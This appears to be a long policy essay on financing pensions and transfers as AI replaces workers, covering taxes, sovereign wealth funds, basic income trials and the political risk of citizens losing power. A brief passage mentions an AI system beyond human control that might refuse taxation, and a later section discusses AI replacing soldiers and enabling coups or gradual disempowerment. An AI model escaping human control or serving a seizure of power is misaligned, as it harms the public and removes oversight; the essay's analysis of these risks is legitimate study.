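The table uses the earlier example of a country whose income grows from 100 to 150 while pensions stay at 12% of income. In this example, workers spend everything they earn. The government compensates pensioners for the consumption tax they pay, because taxing money it has paid out would only cut their pensions. The last column therefore shows the share of workers' and owners' spending that has to go to pensions.

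| | Wages | Owners' income | Share that owners spend | Pensions | Payroll tax needed | Consumption tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | Half | 12 | 20% | 15% |
| Owners receive all the growth | 60 | 90 | Half | 18 | 30% | 17% |
| Wages also fall by half | 30 | 120 | Half | 18 | 60% | 20% |
| Owners also spend less | 30 | 120 | A fifth | 18 | 60% | 33% |

When wages fall by half, the consumption tax has to rise by only a few percentage points, because owners spend more. The government would also need money to support people who had lost their jobs, but it could raise that by taxing the same spending.

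The last row is more worrying. Owners who are already very rich may reinvest most of a further gain, and reinvested profits are not subject to consumption tax until somebody spends them. That could take decades, while pensions are due every month. Owners may also live and spend abroad. A consumption tax can therefore still work when workers lose income, but it works badly if the people who gain do not spend their money in the country.

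### Profits and land

Whether a tax on profits does damage depends on the kind of profit it takes. The normal return is the minimum investors need to earn, given the risk, before they will invest. Economists call any profit above that rent.

Suppose investors need a return of 5%. A machine that earns 6% is worth buying, but a 25% tax on its earnings leaves 4.5%, so nobody buys it. Now suppose an AI company with no close competitors earns 30% on its investment. After the same tax it keeps 22.5% and still invests. The normal return is 5 points of the 30, and the other 25 are rent. The government could take most of that rent without changing the company's decision to invest.

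One way to tax only rent is a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. At a rate of 40%, a company that invests 100 saves 40 in tax, so it puts up only 60 of its own money. If the investment returns 105 a year later, the company pays 42 in tax and keeps 63, which is still 5% more than it put in. The government also earns 5% on the 40 it gave up. If the investment returns 130, both earn 30%, and the government in effect receives 40% of the rent.

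For a tax on economic rent to work, the government must also share the losses when an investment fails, which treasuries dislike doing. Large profits may be a reward for risk. If nine AI companies out of ten go bankrupt, the tenth has to earn a great deal to make investing in all ten worthwhile. Existing corporate taxes approximate a tax on rent because companies can deduct depreciation and interest.

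The revenue could be large. In a country where profits are 60% of GDP and a quarter of them are rent, an 80% tax on rent would raise 12% of GDP, enough to pay the whole pension bill in the example. But nobody knows how much of AI companies' future profit will be rent. Strong competition between the companies would eliminate much of it, and customers would gain through lower prices.

Land is the classic source of rent, because taxing it does not reduce its supply. If a plot earns 5,000 a year and investors want a 5% return, it sells for 100,000. A tax that takes half the earnings lowers the price to 50,000, so the present owner bears the loss and future buyers are no worse off. The tax should exclude buildings so that it does not discourage construction.

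Korinek and Lockwood say that such taxes can currently raise only limited revenue. In a shrinking country, land outside the big cities may also lose value. Many pensioners own a valuable home but have little income, so a government might let them postpone payment until the home is sold. Radio spectrum and satellite orbits are also in fixed supply and could become more valuable as AI spreads. But governments need to be careful about what they count as fixed, because a heavy tax on rare-earth deposits, for example, would discourage companies from looking for new ones.

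Capital can also move abroad to avoid tax. An AI company can transfer its patents to a low-tax country, and although a finished data centre is hard to move, it can build the next one elsewhere. This is a strong argument against one country heavily taxing the normal return to capital. It is a much weaker argument against taxing land, which cannot move, or consumption, which is taxed where the customer lives.

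Most countries tax capital income anyway. Korinek and Lockwood's case against taxing the normal return relies on simplifying assumptions, including that everyone can borrow freely. Weinzierl argues that taxes also help make an economic system legitimate. People may accept large fortunes more readily if the owners visibly contribute, and this could be worth some loss of investment.

### Computing power, tokens and robots

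Some proposals would tax AI more directly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has discussed a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and produce. Other proposals would tax computing power or robots.

Korinek (an unpaid adviser to Anthropic) and Lockwood argue that the effect of a token tax depends on who is using the AI. Suppose a bank can pay 10 for AI to check a document or 12 for a worker to do it. A 30% token tax raises the price of AI to 13, so the bank uses the worker. The work now costs 2 more than it needs to, and the government collects nothing. If the country is short of workers, the bank is also using someone who could have done another job.

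When businesses pay such a tax, it can build up as each company in a supply chain passes it on to the next. VAT avoids this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases. Korinek and Lockwood therefore support taxing tokens or robot services, such as chatbot subscriptions or robotic cleaning, when households buy them but not when businesses do. They compare taxing robots and computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and would avoid such taxes during the first stage.

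In a column for a South Korean newspaper, ITIF objects to all taxes on the use of AI because they would slow its adoption, especially by small companies that cannot easily absorb the cost. It argues that Korea needs AI to spread beyond a few large companies. This is a good argument against taxing business use, particularly in an ageing country that needs machines to replace missing workers. It is weaker against VAT on consumer AI services, and ITIF itself favours better consumption taxes.

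A tax on AI services that applied only to consumers would not raise much at first. If households spent 1% of GDP on these services, a 20% tax would bring in about 0.2% of GDP.

One argument for taxing business use as well comes from Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who have proposed that taxing machines that replace workers could steer inventors towards machines that help workers, which would support wages and wage tax revenue. They find that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. Such a tax also makes less sense where employers cannot find enough workers.

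### If AI systems absorb the output

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, consumption taxes fail too, because too little of the output reaches people who spend it. A company run by AI could reinvest nearly everything and report little taxable profit. Much the same would happen if a few owners had more than they wanted to consume and let their AI companies grow. To tax this wealth, the government would have to tax capital itself, including its normal return.

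Korinek and Lockwood compare the choice of tax rate to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting more today leaves less to grow. In their model, an AI system owns all the capital, and people live on the tax revenue. If capital would multiply by G each year without the tax, revenue after t years is proportional to:

τ × (1 − τ)^t × G^t

A higher rate raises the first term but shrinks the second, and the damage builds up every year. People in the model value a given percentage increase in consumption equally whether they are rich or poor, and they count next year's wellbeing as β (beta) times this year's. At the best rate, the benefit of taking slightly more equals the harm from slower growth:

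1 / τ = β / ((1 − β) × (1 − τ))

The best tax rate is τ = 1 − β, the rate at which people discount the future, and it does not depend on G. Economists often put that discount rate at about 4%, which makes β equal to 0.96.

The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not only to its yearly income. If capital of 100 grows by 20% to 120, a 4% tax takes 4.8, nearly a quarter of the growth, and leaves 115.2. A 20% tax would take 24 in the first year but leave only 96, so its revenue would fall by 4% a year. From the tenth year on, the 4% tax would bring in more each year.

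The 4% figure depends on an assumption about how willing people are to wait for a much higher income later. If they are less willing, the best rate in the same example is about 11%, because people who expect to become far richer have good reason to take more now.

Weinzierl asks why an AI system beyond human control would allow people to tax it. The model assumes that they can. If people remain in control, he thinks the problem is less radical than it sounds, because governments already tax capital and the economy would be so rich that losing some investment would matter little.

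### Owning capital instead of taxing it

A state can also earn income from capital by owning some of it. Norway, the best-known example, taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, which is mostly a tax on rent, and also owns part of the oil fields. The proceeds go into a sovereign wealth fund that invests abroad. At the end of June 2026 the fund held 22.683 trillion kroner (Salvador, 2026, *Why governments build sovereign wealth funds and how they use the money*), roughly four times Norway's yearly GDP. Norway's budget rule limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government puts at 3%. At that rate, the government can spend about 12% of GDP a year without using up the fund. The money goes into Norway's general budget, whereas Alaska pays residents a dividend directly from its oil fund.

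How large would a fund have to be to pay out 10% of GDP every year? If it earns 4% after inflation and GDP does not grow, the answer is 0.10 ÷ 0.04, or 2.5 times GDP. If GDP grows, the fund has to keep part of its return to grow at the same rate:

fund ÷ GDP = 0.10 / (return − growth of GDP)

| Growth of total GDP per year | Fund needed (multiple of GDP) | Years to build it by saving 5% of GDP a year |
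|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 28 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 37 |
| 2% | 5 | 56 |

A shrinking country has an advantage here because its total GDP grows slowly, so the fund does not need to grow much to keep up. If AI raised growth and returns by the same amount, the required size of the fund would not change.

The main difficulty, shown in the last column, is that a country starting now would have to save 5% of GDP for decades while also paying for a growing number of pensioners. Norway could build its fund because it found oil. Borrowing to buy shares would be quicker, but the state would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt.

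Korinek and Lockwood still recommend starting early, because a fund that owns shares in AI companies acts as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but wages and the taxes on them hold up. If AI replaces most workers, tax revenue from wages falls just as the fund's shares become valuable. Buying shares at market prices also does not discourage investment the way a tax on capital does.

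### Proposals for public AI funds and dividends

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund worth about $7 trillion (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would apply to those with more than $200 million in yearly sales (Fortune, 2026). A 5% annual dividend from the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

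Even this fund would be worth less than a quarter of American GDP and would pay out only about 1% of GDP a year. To pay out 10%, it would have to be roughly ten times as large. The dividend would also shrink if AI shares fell. Sanders's office says the companies would bear those losses, not the government, but this is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares.

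The bill resembles the one-time tax on existing wealth in Korinek and Lockwood's theory. Such a tax doesn't harm investment already made, but only if investors believe the government will never repeat it. Founders of new AI companies would have reason to fear losing half their shares too, and companies with sales just below the limit might avoid growing. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

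In April OpenAI itself proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" for every citizen, including people with no investments in financial markets, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that when President Trump was asked in June about giving the public a share in AI companies, he said "We'll look into that". By July OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that other AI companies were meant to contribute too, but none had agreed.

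In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in letting it release new models.

South Korea has gone further than the United States, and is ageing much faster. Its chip makers have made enormous profits from demand for AI. In August 2026 the government announced a Future Fund, described in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026). The fund receives tax revenue above either the budget forecast or the average growth trend of the past ten years, and it can return money to the budget in bad years. It is meant for young people, new industries, poorer regions and education, and does not pay for pensions.

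The plan also ends a rule from 1972 that gave schools 20.79% of domestic tax revenue, however many pupils they had. School funding would instead depend on economic growth and the number of children. An ageing country may have several such rules, which give extra money to services that fewer people use.

The chip boom has not made most Koreans richer. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that household income after inflation fell by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The leader of the ruling party therefore proposed a "K-Bonus", a national dividend paid from the additional tax revenue. The opposition called it "a bill sent to future generations". Some analysts suggested paying each person about 150,000 won ($114), using a fifth of the 38.97 trillion won that the Future Fund plans to spend in 2027. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute replied that the fund's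 rules do not allow this and that parliament would have to approve a supplementary budget.

A permanent dividend would be even smaller than the proposed one-time bonus. If the Future Fund invested all of its reserves, about 129 trillion won, and earned 4% a year after inflation, it could pay each Korean about 100,000 won a year.

Taiwan, another large chip producer, was drafting a bill for its first sovereign wealth fund in November 2026, according to AsianInvestor's *PIF concentrates US equities in SpaceX as AustralianSuper confronts AI shifts* (2026).

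### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

South Korea can tax the AI boom because two of the companies that profit most from it are Korean. Countries such as Italy have many pensioners and few AI companies. Simulations by Ieong and colleagues suggest that these countries' tax revenue could fall if profits move to companies abroad.

The easiest response is to charge VAT on foreign AI services, because the tax depends on where the customer lives. But the customer may end up paying it. Suppose an American company charges an Italian household 100 a year for an AI assistant and Italy adds a tax of 20. If the price rises to 120, the household pays the whole tax. If the company keeps the total at 100 to avoid losing customers, the tax comes out of its profit. A company with large rents is more likely to do this, since it can cut its pre-tax price and still earn more than it needs to.

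The tax raises money for pensions even where Italians pay it themselves, but it cannot make up for income that has left the country. If AI makes Italian companies more productive and Italians keep some of the gain, they have more to spend and pay more VAT. But if foreign AI companies charge enough to take most of the gain, Italy has less to tax.

Owning foreign shares deals with this more directly. Suppose a country pays foreign AI companies 3% of its GDP each year, and half of that is profit. To earn the same amount as that profit from shares returning 4% a year, it would need foreign assets worth about 38% of GDP (1.5 ÷ 4). That is far less than the 2.5 times GDP needed to pay out 10% of GDP a year, and some ageing countries already own large foreign assets through their pension funds and private savers. The assets would have to include the companies that profit from AI, which are hard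 to identify in advance, so a broad mix of shares from around the world is safer. The state can spend the returns only from assets it owns, although it can tax residents' foreign investment income.

A third possibility is a treaty that shares the right to tax AI profits. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the countries leading in AI could coordinate rules on digital taxes, which would prevent tax avoidance and double taxation. But those countries have little reason to give up revenue. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. The minimum tax makes tax havens less attractive, but it brings little revenue to a country where these companies have only customers. A companion plan would have let countries tax some of the profits made from their residents, but it stalled.

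A country can also act alone by taxing the sales of foreign digital companies, but it risks retaliation. Canada dropped such a tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The European Union has far more customers than Canada, so it would be in a stronger position if its members acted together.

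## How do people fare when they live on transfers and not on wages?

A worker who loses a job and goes on state benefits usually loses both income and the work itself, which filled the day and brought contact with other people. They may also lose status, because most societies expect adults of working age to earn a living and attach some stigma to claiming benefits.

If machines did most of the work and the state shared out the proceeds, people would lose their jobs but keep an income. It is less clear whether they would lose status, since their neighbours would be in the same position. No modern economy works like this, so the evidence comes from people who have experienced only part of this arrangement.

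### Cash for people who can still work

From November 2020 to October 2023, two American non-profits paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month without conditions and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has often said that AI may make some form of basic income necessary.

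A German charity ran a smaller trial with larger payments. Recipients in both trials were chosen at random from volunteers aged 21 to 40 with low or below-average incomes.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients / comparison group | 1,000 / 2,000 | 107 / 1,580 |
| Monthly payment, for three years | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| Increase in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Share of recipients with a job | Down 4.1 percentage points | No change |
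| Working hours per week | Down 1 to 2 | Down 1.3 |
| Wellbeing | Better in the first year only | Better throughout, and 18 months afterwards |

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients' households in the American trial earned about 28 cents less for every dollar they received. These households received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group and earned about $3,200 less, which left them about $8,200 better off. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did.

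Recipients used their extra time mainly for leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills, and they spent no more time with other people. They also did not find better jobs, although some had hoped that the money would let them hold out for better offers. They spent most of the money, largely on everyday goods and services, and saved little.

The payments did not improve recipients' health. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients felt less stressed and had less trouble affording food in the first year, but both effects had disappeared by the end of the three years. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and went to hospital more often. Blood tests showed no lasting improvement, and the researchers could rule out even small gains in physical health.

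The German results are much more encouraging. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about two thirds of the comparison group. Their mental health and sense of purpose also improved. They slept longer, spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends and gave away 7% to 8% of the money.

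The German trial had only 107 recipients, so its estimates are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the trials. Bohmann and colleagues point out that all their recipients lived alone when the trial began, so each controlled the whole payment, while the American money went to households of three people on average. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and more generous benefits. The gains may have lasted after the payments ended partly because recipients had saved about a third of the money, or roughly €14,000 each.

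Most recipients in the German trial kept working while they received a secure additional income. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) rules out a change in employment of more than five percentage points in either direction. Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work probably contributed to the gains in wellbeing. The trial therefore can't show how the same people would have felt living on €1,200 a month with no job to go to.

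Many other American trials appear to show that cash does not reduce employment, but most of them are weak evidence. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 programmes between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published results on employment, the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the four of these that paid at least 500 people, it fell by 3.2 points. The smaller trials are less reliable. Where figures are available, trials also lost touch with an average of 37% of their participants, and if people who were doing badly were less likely to answer the final survey, the results would look too good.

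### Lottery winners

People may respond differently to money that lasts. Someone who knows their payments will stop in three years has good reason to keep their job, whereas a lottery prize can supplement income for life.

*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to follow 90,731 working-age Americans who had won at least $30,000 in a lottery. It compared them with people who won in later years, because the two groups differed only in when they won. Winners' earnings fell by about 10% in the first year and did not recover over the next four. Households earned about 50 cents less for each additional dollar a year that the prize allowed them to spend.

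This response is much larger than the 28 cents in the American cash trial, but the difference may be due more to who received the money than to how long it lasted. For each dollar won, winners in the poorest quarter cut their household earnings by little more than half as much as the average winner, and people in the cash trial were mostly poor too.

In an American study, few lottery winners stopped working. An additional $100,000 in winnings reduced the share with a job by 3.7 percentage points, and poorer winners were the most likely to stop. European studies have found smaller effects on earnings.

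If a permanent basic income of $12,000 a year reduced household earnings by 28 to 50 cents for each dollar received, each household would earn about $3,400 to $6,000 less a year. That loss would matter in an ageing country that is short of workers, but far less if machines could do nearly all paid work.

A well-known 1978 study found that 22 lottery winners were not much happier than other people, but it was too small to detect any but a very large effect. A later study of 342 German winners found them more satisfied with their lives, according to Newser's *Winning the lottery is no curse*. Britons who won between £1,000 and £120,000 eventually had better psychological health than people who won little or nothing, according to an abstract quoted by Mother Jones (2006). Other studies have found no improvement in mental health, or even a decline. On balance, unearned money seems more likely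 to help than to harm. But lottery winners can choose whether to go on working, and nobody thinks less of them for winning.

### Is it the work or the status that people miss?

In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families had lost their income when the textile factory closed. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it; for example, loans from the local library fell by about half. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

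Ninety years later, a programme in the same village tested whether work could restore these things. It offered a guaranteed job to everyone who had been unemployed for at least nine months, and nearly all accepted. Kasy and Lehner (2026) report in *Welfare for the 21st century* that participants had much more structure in their days, social contact, sense of shared purpose and recognition. Their incomes rose by only €153 a month, so money is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvements.

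The programme supports the view that work matters apart from pay. But participants also stopped being unemployed in the eyes of their neighbours, so the improvement could have come from the work, the status or both. People who retire help to separate the two:

| What happens | Income | Work | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes unemployed | Falls | Lost | Lost | Life satisfaction falls sharply |
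| An unemployed person takes a guaranteed job | Rises slightly | Gained | Gained | More structure, contact and recognition |
| An unemployed person retires | Changes little | Still none | Gained | Life satisfaction rises |
| A worker retires | Usually falls | Lost | Mostly kept | Life satisfaction changes little on average |

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb analysed German data in 2014 and found that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they had no job before or after. They explain this by a change in social expectations, because society expects an unemployed person of 60 to work but not a pensioner of 65. No longer having to apply for jobs or deal with the benefits office may also have helped.

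Lost income is only part of the harm of unemployment. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann used German data in a 1998 study and found that losing a job reduced life satisfaction by much more than the fall in income could explain. If a government fully replaced lost wages but still treated recipients as people who had failed to find work, most of their unhappiness might remain.

Stigma may also have affected the American cash trial. Recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to report a disability, although this difference had faded by the end of the trial. They may have received diagnoses because they saw doctors more often. Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that people who work less may be more inclined to think of themselves as disabled, because this makes it more acceptable not to have a job.

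Kasy and Lehner argue that a basic income avoids stigma because everyone receives it, so claiming it doesn't suggest that a person has failed. But people might still look down on those who choose not to work.

### What retirement does to people

Retired people are by far the largest group who already live mainly on transfers. Simple comparisons of retirees with workers make retirement look more harmful than it is, because people often stop working when they become ill. Better studies compare people just above and just below the age at which they can first draw a pension. The two groups are very similar, except that those above that age are much more likely to have retired.

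Peter Eibich used this method in Germany in 2015 and found that retirement improved people's mental health and made them feel healthier. They slept more, exercised more often and were free of the strain of work. In the United States, Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans found in 2021 that retirement increased people's sense of purpose. The gain was mostly among less well-off people who had left jobs they disliked. This counts against the view that paid work is the main source of meaning, at least for people whose work gave them little meaning.

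Retirement can also do harm. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found in 2018 that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at age 62, when they first become eligible for Social Security, and they linked the increase to men who stop working. Since many men do not retire at that age, the effect on those who do could be much larger than 2%. Axel Börsch-Supan and Morten Schuth found in 2014 that early retirement in Europe shrinks people's social networks, mainly because they lose contact with friends and colleagues. This leaves them with fewer people to turn to, though it doesn't always make them lonely.

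The results probably differ so much because people retire from different kinds of jobs. Retirement may help someone who leaves an exhausting job and hurt someone whose friends were all at work, and an average across all retired people doesn't show either effect.

Retirement is the closest existing example of a respectable life without work, but it is easier than living in a society without work would be. Most pensioners feel they have earned their pension, and other people agree. Pensioners also have friends from their working lives and often grandchildren. A 25-year-old who had never had a job would have none of this and would need to find a purpose for sixty years instead of twenty.

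Being jobless might be easier in one respect in a society without work than it is now. In a 2003 study of British data, Andrew Clark found that unemployed people, especially men, suffered less when more of the people around them were also unemployed. If status depends on doing what others do, much of the stigma of being jobless could disappear once few people had jobs.

Losing work may harm people even when most of their neighbours have lost it too. In the village of Marienthal in the 1930s, most people lost their work together, so nobody stood out, and they still became apathetic. But they were also very poor, and many had exhausted their benefits, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have done better with a comfortable and secure income.

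### Payments to everyone, without an end date

The main limitation of the cash trials is that they paid a few people for a few years in an economy where almost everyone else worked. Recipients expected to need their jobs again. Their friends were at work during the day, and the payments were too few to change wages, prices or ideas about who deserves respect.

Alaska comes closer in this respect, because it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state invests part of its oil royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose earnings pay for the dividend. In the period that Jones and Marinescu (2022) studied in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, it was typically around $2,000 per person, or $3,900 per household, according to Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*

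Jones and Marinescu estimated what would have happened without Alaska's dividend by combining data from other states into a "synthetic" Alaska that resembled the real one before the payments began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but it increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people may have worked less while Alaskans' extra spending created jobs for others. Employment held up better in industries that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, than in those that sell elsewhere.

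The results from Alaska and the American cash trial are consistent. In the trial, too few people received money for their spending to create many jobs for others. The extra jobs in Alaska appeared because businesses needed people to serve their customers, so the same spending would create few jobs if machines did that work.

Alaska's dividend is also far too small to live on. The 2026 payment was $1,000 plus $200 to help with energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The total is a tenth of what participants in the American trial received in a year.

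The legislature sets the amount of the dividend, and Alaskans argue about it every year because the fund also pays for public services. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in 2026 and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the revenue that the legislature can spend freely (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). For the following budget year, it provided $4.0 billion for both government and dividends (Alaska News, *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year*, 2026). Nearly 600,000 dividends of $1,000 cost about $600 million, or 15% of the $4.0 billion.

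An old state law contains a formula that would often produce a much larger dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents have no automatic right to the amount in the formula. Supporters of lower dividends want to protect public services without introducing an income tax. Keithley (2026) objects in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that cutting the dividend to fund the government makes it harder for poor and middle-income families to pay their bills. A $1,000 cut equals 5% of a $20,000 income but 0.5% of a $200,000 income.

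Alaska's annual payment to residents, including help with energy costs, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,200 in 2026. Residents with jobs still had their wages after losing about $2,000 a year, but anyone living on the payment alone would have lost nearly two thirds of their income.

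## Would citizens who live on the state keep their power over it?

People who lived entirely on transfers would depend on their influence over the government that paid them far more than Alaskans with jobs do. Several writers on AI think a government treats people well mainly when it needs them, so they expect people living on transfers to lose that influence.

### The argument that people would lose their power

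The argument has four steps:

- States have needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight.
- This need gave ordinary people bargaining power, which they used to win the vote, schools and pensions.
- AI and robots that can do nearly all work, including soldiers' work, remove the need.
- People who live on transfers then receive them only for as long as those in control choose to pay.

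Drago and Laine (2025) write in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies care about people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that taxes wages gains from good schools and fair courts because they help its people earn more. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to pay for either. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentives the intelligence curse.

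The military part of the argument draws on research by McInnes and colleagues. Because bronze was scarce, a small elite of charioteers had the best weapons and dominated the battlefield. Power and wealth became more evenly spread with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Armies of drones could concentrate power again.

Workers could lose leverage over the state if it relied less on taxing employment. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* By a rough calculation, if every American worker went on strike for a month, the lost employment taxes would equal about 5.6% of the government's yearly revenue. If these taxes supplied only 10% of revenue, the loss would be about 0.8%.

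Drago and Laine also think competition between countries would discourage generosity. A state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind one that did not. A consumption tax would do less harm to investment, but the resources people consume still could not go to data centres or weapons.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar process in which nobody has to seize power. In their account, people influence the economy, culture and the state openly, through how they vote and what they buy. They also have a less visible influence, because none of these systems works without them. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over the work, the less visible influence fades, and losses in one area lead to losses in others. People with less money have less say in politics, and a government that listens to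 them less may let their incomes fall further.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but no longer decide much, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure even their basic needs.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) expects that elites who no longer needed workers would have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

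### Would voters let it happen?

The main reply is that people in democracies can vote for redistribution. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that if AI replaced most workers, the people demanding support would be a majority instead of a small, poor minority. With enough redistribution, they would also remain the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what these people wanted.

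*What is Work For?* (2026) examines why workers harmed by technology often vote for right-wing populists, although they would gain from redistribution. It focuses on what work gives people besides pay. A party that promised to bring back jobs might therefore beat one that promised a generous allowance.

Goldstein and Salib also use a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that explains why elites give people the vote. Suppose the rich control an output of 100 a year, and the poor have a real chance to revolt in only one year out of five. A revolution would destroy much of the economy but leave the poor with 20 a year. To prevent it, the rich promise them 40 a year. The poor expect the payments to stop once the danger has passed, so the promise is worth only about 8 a year on average, and they revolt. If they get the vote instead, they can set the transfer themselves every year and have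 no reason to revolt.

If AI made revolt impossible, the rich in this model would never offer the vote. But people in democracies already have it, and Goldstein and Salib argue that taking it away requires either broad consent or a coup.

Much therefore depends on how hard a coup would be. Coup leaders now need thousands of soldiers and officials to obey them. If AI did those jobs, the leaders would only need to control the AI. Elections could remain binding if the machines that replaced soldiers and police obeyed the courts and the constitution, but not if they obeyed one person. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary people cheap and powerful weapons, which could give governments more reason to fear them. That might preserve people's bargaining power, but it would be very dangerous.

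*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everybody would. Somebody would own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could take more than half in tax and give it to people. The more likely danger is that a small number of owners, executives and officials would end up in control. Somebody who owns no shares and lives on an allowance might not feel much difference between that and everybody losing power.

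The same notes argue that people would have time to respond to a gradual loss of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI would advance without interruption while people lost their influence. Mass unemployment could well lead to strikes, bans or a change of government before that loss was complete, but people would have to act while they still had the means to enforce their demands.

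### States that live on rents

Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which live mostly on income from oil or other resources. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, where he defined it as a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to cases where foreigners pay the rent directly to the state and only a few people help to generate it, while the majority distribute or spend it.

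Goldstein and Salib object that a country that taxed AI would not fit Beblawi's definition. Much of the income would come from production at home, and private citizens would own the AI. If they shut down their machines or refused to pay tax, the state would lose revenue, much as it does when workers strike. But this gives bargaining power only to owners. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would let ordinary people buy AI assets too. That works only if people receive enough to save, and receive it before they lose the power to demand it.

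A sovereign wealth fund would bring a country closer to Beblawi's definition of a rentier state. If Italy lived on a state fund of foreign AI shares, the income would come from abroad and go straight to the government, and hardly any Italians would help to produce it. Such a fund could therefore weaken citizens' power over the government, even though this kind of ownership best protects the budget of a country without AI companies.

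Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways in which oil could keep a government from becoming democratic:

- Taxation. People who pay little tax may demand less say in how the government spends money. In Jordan, pressure for political representation grew after foreign aid and money sent home by Jordanians abroad fell in the 1980s.
- Spending. The government can buy support with jobs and benefits. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped to prop up one-party rule.
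- Repression. The government can afford larger security forces.
- Modernisation. Oil can make a country rich without the social changes that usually come with growth, such as better education, and that tend to lead to democracy.

The political scientist John Waterbury disputes the idea that taxation leads people to demand democracy. He found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts instead.

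The comparison with AI holds better for some of these mechanisms than for others. AI could make surveillance and policing much cheaper, so repression is a greater concern than it is with oil. The lack of modernisation is a smaller concern, at least at first, because the countries likely to automate early already have educated populations.

### Does oil really hold back democracy?

Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997. Oil exporters were more authoritarian than otherwise similar countries, both inside and outside the Middle East. So were exporters of other minerals, but not exporters of farm products. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private producers. He found at least limited support for the rentier, repression and modernisation explanations.

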